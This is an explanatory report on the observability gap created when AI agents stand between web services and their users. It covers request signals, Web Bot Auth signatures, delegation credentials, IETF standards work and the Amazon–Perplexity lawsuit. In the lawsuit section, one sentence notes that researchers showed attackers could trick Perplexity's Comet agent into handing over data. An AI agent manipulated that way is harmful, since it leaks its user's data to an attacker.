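# Observability when AI agents stand between services and their users

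## What a service sees when an AI agent stands in between

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes a goal from a person or organisation and uses other services to achieve it. For example, when someone asks an agent to book a table or cancel a subscription, the agent uses the website on their behalf. The agent's user is the person or organisation it acts for, its operator is the company or person that runs it, and the service is the website, app or interface it acts on.

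Companies, the regulators who police them and the researchers who study them have always learned what happens on services indirectly, from server logs, traffic figures and complaints. They interpret nearly all of these signals on the assumption that a person is using the service. That assumption becomes less accurate every year. More than half the traffic reaching the websites behind Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters web traffic, is now automated, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), and agents are the fastest-growing part of it.

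The observability gap is the difference between what an overseer could learn when people used a service directly and what it can learn when agents do. The size of the gap depends a good deal on how the agent reaches the service, so this section starts with what a service can learn from an ordinary visit.

### What a web request gives away

When someone opens a shop's page, their browser (the client) sends a request to a computer that the shop owns or rents (the server), which sends the page back. Most of the web works on this client-server model. The server receives only the request and the information sent with it, and has to infer anything else about the person who caused it. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) gives a useful inventory of that information.

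The client has to provide a network address (IP address) so that the server can reply. From this address, the shop can work out roughly where the connection comes from and often whether it belongs to a home broadband line or a data centre. The client volunteers other information. The user-agent string identifies the client, for instance as Chrome on a Mac, but anyone can fake it. Cookies are short pieces of text that the site left in the browser on an earlier visit and that the browser sends back, so the shop can recognise a returning browser without knowing whose it is. A login ties the request to an account. The server adds the time and writes much of this into a log, one line per request.

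These signals were imprecise long before agents. An office or a VPN can put hundreds of people behind one network address, so a site that limits each visitor's request rate has to guess how many visitors an address represents. Cloudflare gives the example of a site that allows ten requests a second from an ordinary address and a hundred from a shared one.

Most marketing departments look at an analytics tool rather than the log. The tool depends on a small script in the page, which runs in the visitor's browser once the page has loaded and sends a message (a beacon) with details such as screen size, clicks and scrolling. A client that downloads the page but never runs the script therefore appears in the log but not in the analytics tool. *Which Bots Show Up in Your Analytics?*, by a developer who writes as findutils, reports a November 2026 test in which ten kinds of automated client each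 visited a test page three times. The clients that only downloaded the page hit it 15 times and sent no beacon. Every client that drove a real browser sent one, and two of those looked like a person. The downloads carried user-agent strings copied from AI companies' documentation, so the test doesn't show how the companies' real programs behave.

### Five ways to stand in between

Without AI, a person who wants a quiet kettle for under £40 might open pages in three shops, read some reviews, hesitate over a delivery charge and come back in the evening to buy. The shop that makes the sale records a few dozen log lines, and its analytics tool shows two visits, a search for "quiet" and a long pause at the checkout. An AI system can come between this buyer and the shop in five ways, with quite different effects on that record.

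Sometimes the shop gets no visit while the buyer is comparing products. The buyer asks a chatbot for a recommendation, and the chatbot answers from what it learned in training or from a stored copy of the web. A crawler, a program that collects pages in bulk, had copied the shop's pages earlier. OpenAI runs one crawler for training and another for search, and if a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. The shop can't tell from the crawler's log entry how many people later asked about kettles, and it has no record of the buyer's comparison. When the buyer then visits the site directly, lands on one product page and pays within two minutes, the analytics tool records what looks like an unusually quick decision.

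A fetcher, a program that downloads a page for an AI system without displaying it or running its scripts, leaves a little more evidence. When a question to ChatGPT calls for a fresh page, OpenAI may send a fetcher that identifies itself as ChatGPT-User in its user-agent string. The shop's log records the request and its time, but not who asked the question or why, and the analytics tool records nothing. Cloudflare complains that site owners cannot tell whether such a download serves one private report or feeds the training of a model. That seems too strong for OpenAI's programs, since the company gives its fetcher and its training crawler different names and publishes network addresses to check them against. The complaint does hold for a client that hides what it is. The kettle buyer still has to visit the shop to pay, and if they follow a link from the chat, the analytics tool may credit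 the visit to ChatGPT.

A buyer who uses a remote agent need not visit the shop. The agent runs on its operator's computers, so the requests come from there and not from the buyer's device. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports a current example, agents called dots that each have their own cloud computer. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) treats such agents as intermediaries that remove the server's view of the user. In an account of that paper, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, Rijo (2026) points out that intermediaries are not new. VPNs have done something similar for years, but a site could block them and ask people to switch them off. Cloudflare, which sells tools for managing this traffic, argues that blocking stops being an option once most visitors arrive through an agent.

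A remote agent usually drives a full browser, so scripts run and the analytics tool counts a visit. What changes is nearly everything that used to point to the buyer:

- The network address belongs to a data centre. Arcjet, a security firm, classes such addresses as "hosting" and associates them with abuse.
- The cookies are the cloud browser's own, as Notebookcheck notes, so a customer of ten years looks like a newcomer until the agent signs in.
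- The apparent source of the visit can be wrong. Seer Interactive's *The New Analytics Blind Spot* (2025) describes a test with an early OpenAI agent, since withdrawn. Told to go to the marketing agency's website, it counted as a direct visitor. Told to find the website, it searched with Bing and counted as a visitor from Bing.

A service can't always identify an agent from its user-agent string. In *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, Willison (2025) sent OpenAI's agent at the time to a page that logged every header, or line of information sent with a request. The user-agent string listed Chrome on a Mac, another header listed Linux, and only a cryptographic signature tied the request to ChatGPT. OpenAI's cloud browser still signs its requests, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, while the agents that Google hosts include the name Google-Agent in the user-agent string.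 A shop that reads only user-agent strings will therefore recognize Google's agent but could easily mistake OpenAI's for a person using a Mac.

When OpenAI's cloud browser launched in July 2026, it could neither sign in to websites nor make payments, according to *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, published by OpenAI. Since 2 December, dots have been able to sign in with a user's saved logins once the user approves, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). If the kettle buyer approves, the shop can again link the visit to a customer account, even though it comes from a data centre.

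A local agent runs on the user's device, often in the user's browser session, so the service still sees almost everything it would see without an agent, including the user's network address, cookies and login. Much of the published testing concerns ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the browser is no longer in service. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, gave 9 August as its closing date, and MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026) reported that OpenAI was moving some of its agent features to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension.

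HUMAN Security, which sells detection tools, found that the part of Atlas that loaded pages received the same kind of command whether the person or the agent had issued it, so websites got the same thing either way. On basic checks, both Atlas and Comet, a rival browser from the AI company Perplexity, looked almost identical to ordinary Chrome, although HUMAN Security did find small technical differences. Adobe's *OpenAI Atlas and Customer Journey Analytics* reports that pages opened in Atlas ran the analytics script as they would in any other browser. An agent that works inside the buyer's own copy of Chrome should be at least as hard to detect. The shop's record of the kettle purchase is therefore complete but misleading, because the shop will read the software's clicks as a customer's habits.

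The last route skips the website. An agent can use a programming interface (API), which lets software request a price or place an order and get back data instead of a web page. ChatGPT may use a connected app this way instead of its cloud browser when the app can do the job. Shops have begun to accept orders like this from inside a chat. Seer Interactive, a marketing data company, calls such sales invisible to standard analytics because there is no visit to measure, although the order and the payment still go through the merchant's own systems. The shop can normally tell which company's software placed the order, because these interfaces usually require a key, but it learns nothing about what the buyer looked at first.

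The table shows what each party holds once the kettle has shipped. The payment column is based on how card payments generally work, and details vary between providers.

| Route | Shop's log | Analytics tool | Operator | Payment company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Every page request, with the buyer's address, cookies and login | Two visits, a search, a pause at the checkout | No operator | Card, amount, shop, time; often details of the buyer's device |
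| Answer without a visit | An old crawl; later a short visit by the buyer | One short visit | The buyer's question and the answer | As with no AI |
| Fetcher | A download under the fetcher's name; later a short visit by the buyer | One short visit, perhaps credited to the chatbot | The question, the pages downloaded, the answer | As with no AI |
| Remote agent | Page requests from a data centre, perhaps signed; the account if the agent signs in | Visits that seem to come from a new person | The goal, each step, the rival shops | Card, amount, shop, time; any device details are the operator's |
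| Local agent | The same kinds of line as with no AI | Visits that seem to come from the buyer | Varies: from a full record to none outside the buyer's device | As with no AI |
| Programming interface | A few calls under the operator's key, and an order | Nothing | The conversation, the options shown, the order | Card, amount, shop, time; perhaps no device details |

Buying a kettle is an easy case because the shop has to deliver it, so the shop gets a name and delivery address whichever route the request takes. A newspaper or timetable site gets neither, so it may not know whom it has served when the request comes through a remote agent or a fetcher.

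### What people do with the signals

Services use data about their visitors to fix problems and to decide what to stock and how much to spend on advertising. If buyers keep leaving an online shop at the postcode field, the shop fixes the field. If searches for "quiet kettle" bring in many visitors, the shop stocks more quiet kettles and pays more to advertise them. Cloudflare also lists defensive uses, such as telling an attack from ordinary heavy traffic and catching fake accounts and advertising fraud.

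Regulators use similar signals to spot harm and enforce rules. A consumer authority that suspects a company of making cancellation too hard, often because of complaints, might ask how many customers opened the cancellation page and how many gave up halfway. Researchers use traffic data or browsing records from volunteers to measure behaviour, such as whether people compare prices before they buy or whether a warning label puts them off.

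Agents distort these signals even when all of them still arrive. They work around the clock and in parallel, and as Cloudflare observes in the paper that Rijo describes, they tolerate friction that no person would. If cancelling takes nine screens, people get fed up and leave, which gives the service evidence that the process is bad. When an agent completes all nine, the service records a successful cancellation instead. Agents can also inflate counts, since one buyer's agent may open sixty kettle pages where the buyer would have opened four.

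### Where the information goes

Most of what the shop no longer learns still exists. To buy a kettle, an agent has to receive the goal, load the pages and choose between them, and a remote agent does all of this on the operator's computers. Xcelcor reports that a dot has an Activity view where the user can open a task and see each step. According to Magic Mirror Security, OpenAI kept screenshots and action logs from ChatGPT's earlier agent mode until the user deleted the chat, then removed them within 90 days.

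The operator may end up with more information than the shop ever had. The shop could see that a visitor searched for "quiet". The operator may have the reason in the buyer's own words (a baby sleeps next to the kitchen), along with the two rival shops and why the agent passed them over. The information has usually moved rather than vanished, but the shop can't tell the difference, and neither can a regulator who only knows to ask the shop.

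Some information is lost altogether. If nobody hesitates over the delivery charge, there is no hesitation to record. When an answer comes from training data, the operator has the conversation but can't tell from it which shops' pages shaped the answer. When someone runs a local agent such as OpenClaw on their own machine, the user and operator may be the same person, and the fullest record may be on their laptop.

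### Three questions that people often merge

"Was that a bot?" can mean at least three things: is this an agent, which agent is it and who operates it, or who is it acting for? Answering one of these questions often leaves the others open.

In the request that Willison captured, for example, the signature showed that the visitor was an agent run by OpenAI but did not indicate that Willison had sent it. When a local agent shops in a logged-in browser, the shop can see which customer's account is in use but not that software is using it. A training crawler works for the company that runs it, so identifying the operator also identifies whom the crawler serves. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* distinguishes bots with "direct" access, which their operators control, from bots with "intermediary" access, which end users can control, and puts ChatGPT agent in the second group.

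A login shows whose account an agent is using, but not whether the account holder asked it to buy a particular kettle, or any kettle at all. That becomes important when somebody disputes the charge. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, a 2025 position paper, argues that services dealing with an agent must be able to verify who delegated authority to it.

Proposals for closing the gap draw on three kinds of tool. In identification, an agent or its operator gives the service a name that the service can check. Attestation is a signed statement by a party in a position to know, for instance about which software a machine is running. An audit trail is a record of actions complete enough for someone else to reconstruct who did what, when and on whose authority.

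## The view that agents should identify themselves

One way to narrow the observability gap is to have every agent identify itself to services in a way they can verify. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) established this idea in AI governance. It defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and assesses three kinds of measure that would provide more of it: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier lets anyone who deals with an agent know that it is an agent, and ideally which one. The paper considers agents ranging from those that one company runs centrally to those that people run for themselves, and discusses how the measures would affect privacy and the concentration of power. Engineers have since worked out identifiers for the web in much more detail, and these raise the same two concerns.

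### The case for a name

A company might run a remote agent for 40,000 people, 300 of whom use it to try stolen passwords on an online shop's login page. All the requests come from the same data centre. If the shop can't tell the agent's users apart, it has to block all 40,000 or put up with the 300. If it knows which company runs the agent, it can at least complain to that company. If the company also marks which requests belong to the same user, the shop can block the 300 and keep serving the rest.

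The team behind reCAPTCHA, Google's service for telling people from bots, made much the same argument in 2025 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which agrees many of the internet's technical standards. Their slides, *reCAPTCHA and agents*, proposed tracking each operator's reputation, so that a few bad users don't cause everyone else to lose access. Bad users would lower their operator's reputation, which gives the operator a reason to deal with them. The team also wanted a way to report a bad interaction back to the agent. They neither needed nor wanted authoritative proof of who the user was. Many others who say agents should identify themselves aren't asking for people's names either.

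A regulator who finds a name in the shop's log knows whom to ask for the fuller record. An investigator who finds only a data-centre address may never reach the operator. This is probably the best argument for the view from the standpoint of oversight, and it requires no information about the user.

A name that nobody else can use also protects honest operators. If someone copies the user-agent string of OpenAI's fetcher, whatever they do appears in a shop's log as OpenAI's activity.

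Cloudflare set out the view at length in a paper by Bryan Becker dated 5 November 2026. The paper is mainly about remote agents and rests on what Cloudflare calls the Intermediation Principle, which holds that the business relationship between users and sites, and everyone's responsibilities for security, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". Under this rule, a shop should be able to recognise, serve and hold to account a customer who sends an agent, just as if the customer had come in person. The same goes for the agent itself and the company that runs it, since software can act in ways that people can't.

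Taken literally, the rule lets a service ask an agent only for the kind of identification it would have had from a direct visit. A shop whose customers log in can ask an agent for something equivalent, but a newspaper that lets people read free articles anonymously can't use the rule to start asking for names.

Cloudflare lists 14 problems that agents create, nearly all of them for websites. As Rijo describes them, some involve fraud and security, such as disputed orders and abused passwords. In others, a shop no longer recognises its customers, or a site loses revenue because an agent reads an article and nobody sees the advertisement beside it. These problems are real for websites, but a person who uses an agent to avoid advertisements would hardly consider the unseen advertisement a problem.

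The paper also sets out a four-level scale of user identity, and Cloudflare already offers its customers a tool that tells users apart without naming them. The Hashed User ID lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent without blocking the agent's other users. A hash function turns an input, such as an account number, into a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, and a well-designed hash makes it very hard to recover the account from the string. In the example above, the shop could block 300 strings. If every site receives the same string for the same user, sites can combine their records to work out where that user has been. Giving each site a different string prevents this.

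For the longer term, Cloudflare wants open standards that let an agent prove who it is and whom it works for. It has announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take the work to standards bodies. Cloudflare had not named the coalition's members when Rijo wrote about it on 8 November.

Cloudflare sells bot management software, which controls which automated visitors can enter a website, so it benefits when agents have to identify themselves. The day before the paper appeared, Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) promoted new tools for controlling personal agents. The paper also describes controls that customers could use that same week, including one that blocks some agents only on pages with advertisements. Cloudflare's commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it may help explain why the paper weighs harms from the website's point of view.

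### How an agent signs a request

The technical basis for most of these plans is Web Bot Auth, a way for an agent to sign its web requests. The newest version comes from engineers at Cloudflare and Google. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains why older methods fall short. User-agent strings are easy to fake. An operator that rents cloud computers uses network addresses that belong to the cloud company, and a block of its own is expensive. An operator could agree on a password with each website, but this works only for a few partners, not for the whole web.

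Under Web Bot Auth, the operator generates a pair of keys and signs with the private key, which it keeps secret. Others can use the public key to check signatures but not to produce them. The operator publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed place on its web domain. The agent then adds three lines to each request: where to find the key, what the signature covers and how long it is valid, and the signature itself.

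In the invented request below, an agent whose operator owns the domain agent.example asks shop.example for its page on a quiet kettle. The long values are shortened.

```
GET /kettles/quiet
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
   "signature-agent";key="sig1");
   created=1796464800; expires=1796465100;
   keyid="k7"; tag="web-bot-auth"
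Signature: sig1=27
```

The agent signed the items in the inner brackets: the method (GET, a request to read a page), the authority (the website's name), the page's path and the Signature-Agent line. The two long numbers are 10:00 and 10:05 UTC on 5 December 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970.

The signature, 27, is a simplified example made with textbook RSA, using numbers small enough to check by hand. RSA is a method of signing, and Web Bot Auth allows a hardened form of it. The public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. The agent's software put the signed parts into a standard text and used a hash function to reduce that text to a short fingerprint, which we can suppose was 15. To sign, it raised 15 to the power of 7, divided by 33, and took the remainder, 27. When the request arrives at 10:02, the shop checks the signature as follows.

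1. It fetches the directory from agent.example, or uses a copy that it saved earlier, and finds that key k7 is the pair 3 and 33.
2. It checks that 10:02 falls between the two times in the request.
3. It builds the same standard text from the request that arrived, and computes the fingerprint for itself. It gets 15.
4. It raises the signature to the power of 3, which gives 19,683, and divides by 33. The remainder is 15, the same as the fingerprint, so the signature is valid.

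If someone had changed the path in transit to point to a more expensive kettle, the shop would have computed a different fingerprint and the last step would have failed. A forger needs the private key, and to work it out from the public key they would have to factor 33 into 3 times 11. That is easy here but enormously harder with real keys, which have more than 600 digits.

The check can also be inconclusive. If agent.example is offline and the shop has no saved copy of the directory, the shop can't tell whether the signature is valid. Meunier and Major want websites to treat such a request as unverified rather than invalid, because an outage isn't evidence of bad faith. They recommend the same for requests without a signature, which are still the majority, because the shop can't infer anything from a missing signature, including whether the visitor is software.

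The signature in the invented request covers more than the minimum. An agent may sign only the website's name and the Signature-Agent line, but then anyone who obtains the request can reuse its signature on any page of that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. Signing the method and path as well reduces the risk, because a thief could then only request the same kettle page again.

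None of these parts includes the body of a request, which holds the quantity and delivery address from an order form. An agent can add a fingerprint of the body and sign that too, but it doesn't have to. A log of signed requests could therefore prove that an agent placed an order but not what it ordered, which is a serious weakness for anyone hoping to use the log in a dispute.

Another weakness is that the protocol has no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The operator can remove the key from the directory, but websites go on accepting it until they refresh their saved copies, and the sample directory in the draft lets them keep a copy for a day.

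### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at agent.example signed those parts of the request. It doesn't prove who runs agent.example, which may belong to a well-known company or may have been registered yesterday. It also doesn't prove who the user is, what the user authorised or whether the request is well meant. An operator that has ruined its reputation can abandon its domain and start again under another. Meunier and Major say that they don't try to prevent this, and that the protocol is for honest clients that want websites to recognise them.

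Cloudflare acknowledges in *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) that identity alone doesn't guarantee responsible behaviour. It introduces a system that keeps checking whether the bots on its approved list respect websites' wishes, for instance by obeying robots.txt, a file that asks bots to stay away from certain pages, and by slowing down when a site replies that it is getting too many requests. On this account, identification is useful because it allows a record of each bot's conduct to build up. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a way for sites to limit unwanted traffic without tying requests to particular senders.

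How much a signature reveals about the user depends on who else shares the key. A large operator signs for millions of people, so its key doesn't single out any of them. Someone who runs an agent on a laptop and signs with their own key gives every website an identifier that belongs to one person. In June 2026 Meunier and Major still forbade keys tied to a specific individual. In their September version, they only warn that such a key exposes personal information and makes tracking possible. They add that the protocol is wrong for anyone who would rather not identify their agent.

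### Adding the user and the limits of the task

An agent needs a second document, a delegation credential, that lets others verify which user it acts for and what that user has authorised it to do. Most proposals build on OAuth, the standard behind the screens where you choose whether an app may see your calendar. The user logs in with the service that holds the account, reads what access the app requests and approves it. The app then receives a token, a piece of data that gives access only to what the user approved, and never receives the password.

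An ordinary OAuth token was meant for an app that does a few predictable things, and a service may treat whoever presents it as the user. An agent needs a token that distinguishes it from the user. Block, a payments company, built such a system for its own software, and its *Who's asking* offers a clear vocabulary for this distinction. The vocabulary might apply to the kettle as follows.

| Part of the delegation | In the kettle purchase |
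|---|---|
| Subject: the user whose authority is involved | The buyer, as a registered customer of the shop |
| Actor: the software doing the work | The agent from agent.example |
| Capability: a named permission | Placing an order |
| Delegated authority: the part of the user's authority that the actor may use | One kettle, at most £40, before midnight |
| Decision point: where a service evaluates the request | The shop's checkout |

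At checkout, the shop would check the request's signature and the customer's credential. The signature shows that the request comes from a holder of agent.example's key, and the credential shows that the customer let that agent buy one kettle for up to £40. An order for two kettles would fail. If the designers tie the credential to the agent's key, an order from another agent that had copied the credential would fail too. If the customer later disputes the charge, the shop can produce the signed request and the credential, which are better evidence than a login.

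The credential records what the user allowed, which is broader than what the user wanted. A very loud £39 kettle would pass every check in the table, even if the user wanted a quiet one. No credential can list everything a person cares about, and someone who has to approve long lists of limits may soon stop reading them.

The Web Bot Auth working group will not supply this second document. Its charter, in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, excludes end-user authentication, and Meunier and Major leave authorisation and delegation out of the protocol. Other groups are working on those. Tech Policy Press' *The internet was built for human agency* describes IETF proposals for linking identity, authorisation and delegation, as well as Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different vendors find each other and communicate. It argues that these seemingly separate standards discussions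 amount to an "authority layer" for the internet, and that somebody should connect them.

Agent identification has progressed faster in shopping, where the payment networks had a reason to act. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, which both use Web Bot Auth to authenticate agents. An operator registers its shopping agent with a payment network, and the agent signs its requests. A company such as Cloudflare can then check that the traffic comes from a registered agent before it reaches the shop.

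A shop that has never heard of agent.example learns little from a valid signature alone, but it learns more if the agent is registered with Visa, which it knows. According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare partners with Visa and Mastercard to secure AI agent shopping* (2025), merchants want to know whether an agent is an approved one or a malicious bot, whether it represents an existing customer, and what the customer told it to do. A registered agent's signature establishes only the first of these. The other two require information about the customer and the task, which must accompany the request in some other form.

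These schemes also cover only agents that shop. No payment network vouches for an agent that cancels a subscription, looks up a train or reads the news, and much of what regulators and researchers want to observe happens during tasks like these.

### Several agents in a row

So far there has been one agent between the buyer and the shop. Suppose instead that the buyer's assistant, which company A runs, passes the job to a specialist shopping agent from company B, which visits the shop using a cloud browser that B rents from company C.

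The shop can check C's signature, and may be able to check B's as well, because Web Bot Auth lets a request carry several signatures. In Meunier and Major's example, Alice's agent uses somebody else's remote browser. Both the agent and the browser sign the request, and the browser's signature also covers the agent's. The website can then establish that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. Meunier and Major expect a separate specification to deal with delegation and chains.

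The shop cannot see Company A at all. A asked B to find a quiet kettle for under £40, and if A signed that message, the signature covers a request addressed to B. B then wrote a new request for the shop. Under the draft's rules, a later signer may not cover an earlier signature with its own if it has changed the parts of the message that the earlier one covers. This is sensible, since the shop would have nothing to check the old signature against. The shop can therefore verify the trail only as far back as B, although the buyer is A's customer.

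No single standard covers this gap. The working group's charter excludes interfaces between agents. Another IETF group, WIMSE, works on how pieces of software prove their identity to one another across different systems. At its July 2026 meeting, someone asked whether its signature draft was aligned with Web Bot Auth, and the IETF minutes record the answer as "No". OAuth tokens can list earlier actors, but only as background information. Under OAuth's rules, a service may use only the current actor when deciding whether to grant access.

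An investigator who starts from the shop's log would have to trace the request through C's records to B, through B's to A, and through A's to the buyer. This works if all three companies kept records that can be matched and are willing, or obliged, to hand them over. The reCAPTCHA team told the IETF in 2025 that it wanted to know about the whole stack of agents behind a request, but the September draft provides no way to do this.

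### Where the standard stands

The IETF approved the working group's charter on 23 October 2025, according to the group history in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* (2025). The group had until the end of April 2026 to send the steering group that approves IETF standards two specifications: one on authentication and one on conveying further information about a bot. Operational advice was due by the end of August.

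The group missed all three dates. In early September 2026, its page listed no document for any of them. The authentication draft by Meunier and Major became an official group document only on 1 September, four months after the group was due to finish work on it, and had not yet gone to the steering group. In June, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), which proposes a format for the further information, was still a draft its authors had submitted on their own.

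Some of the delay began at the group's meeting in Montreal, twelve days after it received its charter. According to the minutes (IETF, 2025), several experienced participants, including Eric Rescorla and Martin Thomson, asked what problem the group was trying to solve. The chairs replaced the detailed presentations with a review of the background, and at the end they acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the charter. By July 2026, the agenda (IETF, 2026) gave 40 minutes each to signed requests and Rescorla's anonymous alternative.

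OpenAI already signs requests from its cloud browser, and the card schemes build on a protocol that is still changing. For example, the September draft requires a new format for the Signature-Agent line, but existing deployments still send the old one.

### Who decides which agents are welcome

A website that has verified an agent's name still has to decide whether to trust the agent. Few online shops will want to research thousands of operators, so most will probably rely on a list that someone else keeps, such as Cloudflare's. Lee's *The age of agents* describes how Cloudflare vets bots that are transparent about who they are and what they do, and why this is harder for agents directed by many different users.

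Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signatures as a building block but objects to Cloudflare's list. To join, an operator must apply, comply with Cloudflare's policy and reach a minimum traffic volume, and Cloudflare removes entries that become inactive. The article calls the programme "centralized and curated", and describes it as quality control for Cloudflare's customers and gatekeeping for the rest of the web. A student who writes an agent for a dozen friends could sign every request correctly and still never have enough traffic to qualify.

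Several people in Montreal had the same concern. Alissa Cooper expected commercial operators to be fine but worried about well-meaning independent ones with little money. Daniel Gillmor feared that the whole effort might be a fast lane for well-resourced providers. Mark Nottingham, who had presented Cloudflare's case for bot authentication a few months earlier, also raised the risk that bots would become centralised as their reputations built up.

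In reply, the charter commits the group to weigh the burden on bots and websites, "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks", and to address the effects on the openness of the web. It also keeps reputation out of the standard. The protocol fits these commitments quite well, because anyone with a domain can publish a key and start signing without first registering anywhere or making an arrangement with the website. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* makes a similar case for the company, noting that anyone can implement the standards it builds on and describing Cloudflare as "one option, not the whole stack".

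This settles who may sign, but not which agents sites will admit. The charter excludes reputation, which keeps gatekeepers out of the protocol but leaves that role to whoever runs the most popular list. Cloudflare employs one of the draft's two authors, keeps such a list and sells the filter that applies it. Under the charter, openness is to be covered in the operational advice due in August 2026, which the group has not yet delivered.

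Gillmor raised another case in Montreal that bears directly on oversight. Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, might want its bot to find out what price a shop shows to an anonymous visitor. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it a different price. Samuel Schlesinger found the scenario very compelling and said that enabling a site to block Consumer Reports would be a bad outcome. The September draft lists "providing different content to bots" among the uses of a verified identifier. Signing is voluntary, so Consumer Reports could leave its requests unsigned, but that works only while shops admit software that doesn't sign.

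## The view that an agent is only its user's tool

In 2025 Amazon asked Perplexity to make the agent in its Comet browser identify itself in Amazon's online shop, and Perplexity refused. In Perplexity's view, an agent that follows a person's instructions is part of that person's browser, so Amazon is dealing with its own customer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights organisation, supported Perplexity when Amazon sued. In August 2026 a federal appeals court also sided with Perplexity, but only on what counts as "access" under two anti-hacking laws.

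### The case for leaving agents unlabelled

Browsers have always acted for their users. The web's technical standards call a browser a "user agent", hence the user-agent string. A browser can block pop-ups, fill in an address or read a page aloud to someone who can't see it, and nobody expects it to ask the website first. PPC Land (2026) reports that Perplexity's lawyers compared Comet with Safari in their opening brief to the appeals court. They argued that Perplexity doesn't visit Amazon when a woman shops there using Comet, just as Apple doesn't when she uses Safari. The agent, which Perplexity calls the Assistant, sends the company only what she can see in her browser window, "akin to what a person would see from looking over the user's shoulder".

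A customer with an Amazon account also has permission to search the shop, look up old orders and pay. Perplexity argued that the customer can let software do the same things in their account without further permission from Amazon. The Assistant can't sign in on its own, and the user has to approve a purchase. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) adds that most Amazon pages are open even to people without an account.

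Perplexity and EFF expect shops to use a label to keep rivals out, not just to keep records, which might seem harmless. Perplexity alleged that Amazon wanted to recognise the Assistant to block it, "forcing customers to view its advertisements". Amazon earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to DoNews' *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (2026), a Chinese column on Amazon's treatment of agents. Amazon also had its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which at the time of EFF's brief covered only products sold on Amazon.

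EFF gave examples of companies using anti-hacking law against software their customers had chosen. In 2020 Facebook threatened the developers of a small browser that changed how Facebook looked. Airlines have targeted fare comparison sites, and EFF cites an estimate that losing these comparisons costs American travellers $7.3 billion a year. EFF argued that if websites could forbid any tool that changes how people use them, they could also forbid password managers and screen readers.

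Some of the people who need to go unlabelled are themselves overseers. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, wrote a program that posed as an Amazon customer without a Prime subscription, and found that Amazon's price rankings hid the best deals from many customers. The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute argued in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) that journalists and researchers depend on tools much like Comet's agent. If ProPublica's program had identified itself, Amazon could have shown it different rankings, which is the problem Gillmor raised about Consumer Reports.

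### How the dispute reached court

The dispute began before Comet existed. In late 2024, Perplexity offered a feature that ordered goods from Amazon through accounts that Perplexity managed. Writing as Amazon's lawyer in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Kaba (2025) says Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the companies reached terms. Comet launched in July 2025. In August, Amazon noticed agent activity from a browser that presented itself as Google Chrome, and asked Perplexity to identify the agent. Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours, according to Kaba, Perplexity released a version that bypassed the block.

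Perplexity replied that it had no legal duty to use any particular user-agent string. Comet uses Chromium, the open-source software that Chrome is built on, and Perplexity said that other Chromium browsers, such as Edge, Brave and Opera, send substantially the same string. That is only partly convincing, because Edge and Opera, unlike Brave, add a short name of their own at the end. Even a string that included "Comet" would show only which browser the customer was using, but Amazon wanted to know when the agent was acting.

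Kaba gave several reasons. The agent might not choose the best price or delivery method, and it didn't offer customers the option to add an item to a delivery already on its way. Security researchers had shown that attackers could trick Comet into handing over data, and Perplexity made such risks harder for Amazon to manage by disguising the agent. Amazon had also spent money tracing and blocking the agent, and then had to start again.

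Perplexity answered that Amazon had produced no evidence that any customer had complained about the Assistant or had trouble with it. That is a fair point in a lawsuit but weak evidence that agents do no harm. A customer who pays £3 too much for a kettle may never find out, and a shop that can't separate agents' orders from other orders can't compare the prices paid or the number of returns. Amazon spotted Comet in August, so it could detect some agent activity, but a label would have made the comparison much easier.

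Advertising is the other part of Amazon's case, and Perplexity used it to argue that Amazon's real motive was revenue. According to PPC Land, Amazon had complained internally that its advertisers don't pay to show advertisements to "automated agents". Amazon has an interest in making customers look at advertisements, but its advertisers also have a legitimate interest in an accurate count of views. Amazon can't exclude pages that only software has seen if the software looks like a customer.

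Amazon sued on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart. To win under the CFAA, a company has to show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond its authorisation, and by doing so obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The same provisions apply in criminal cases.

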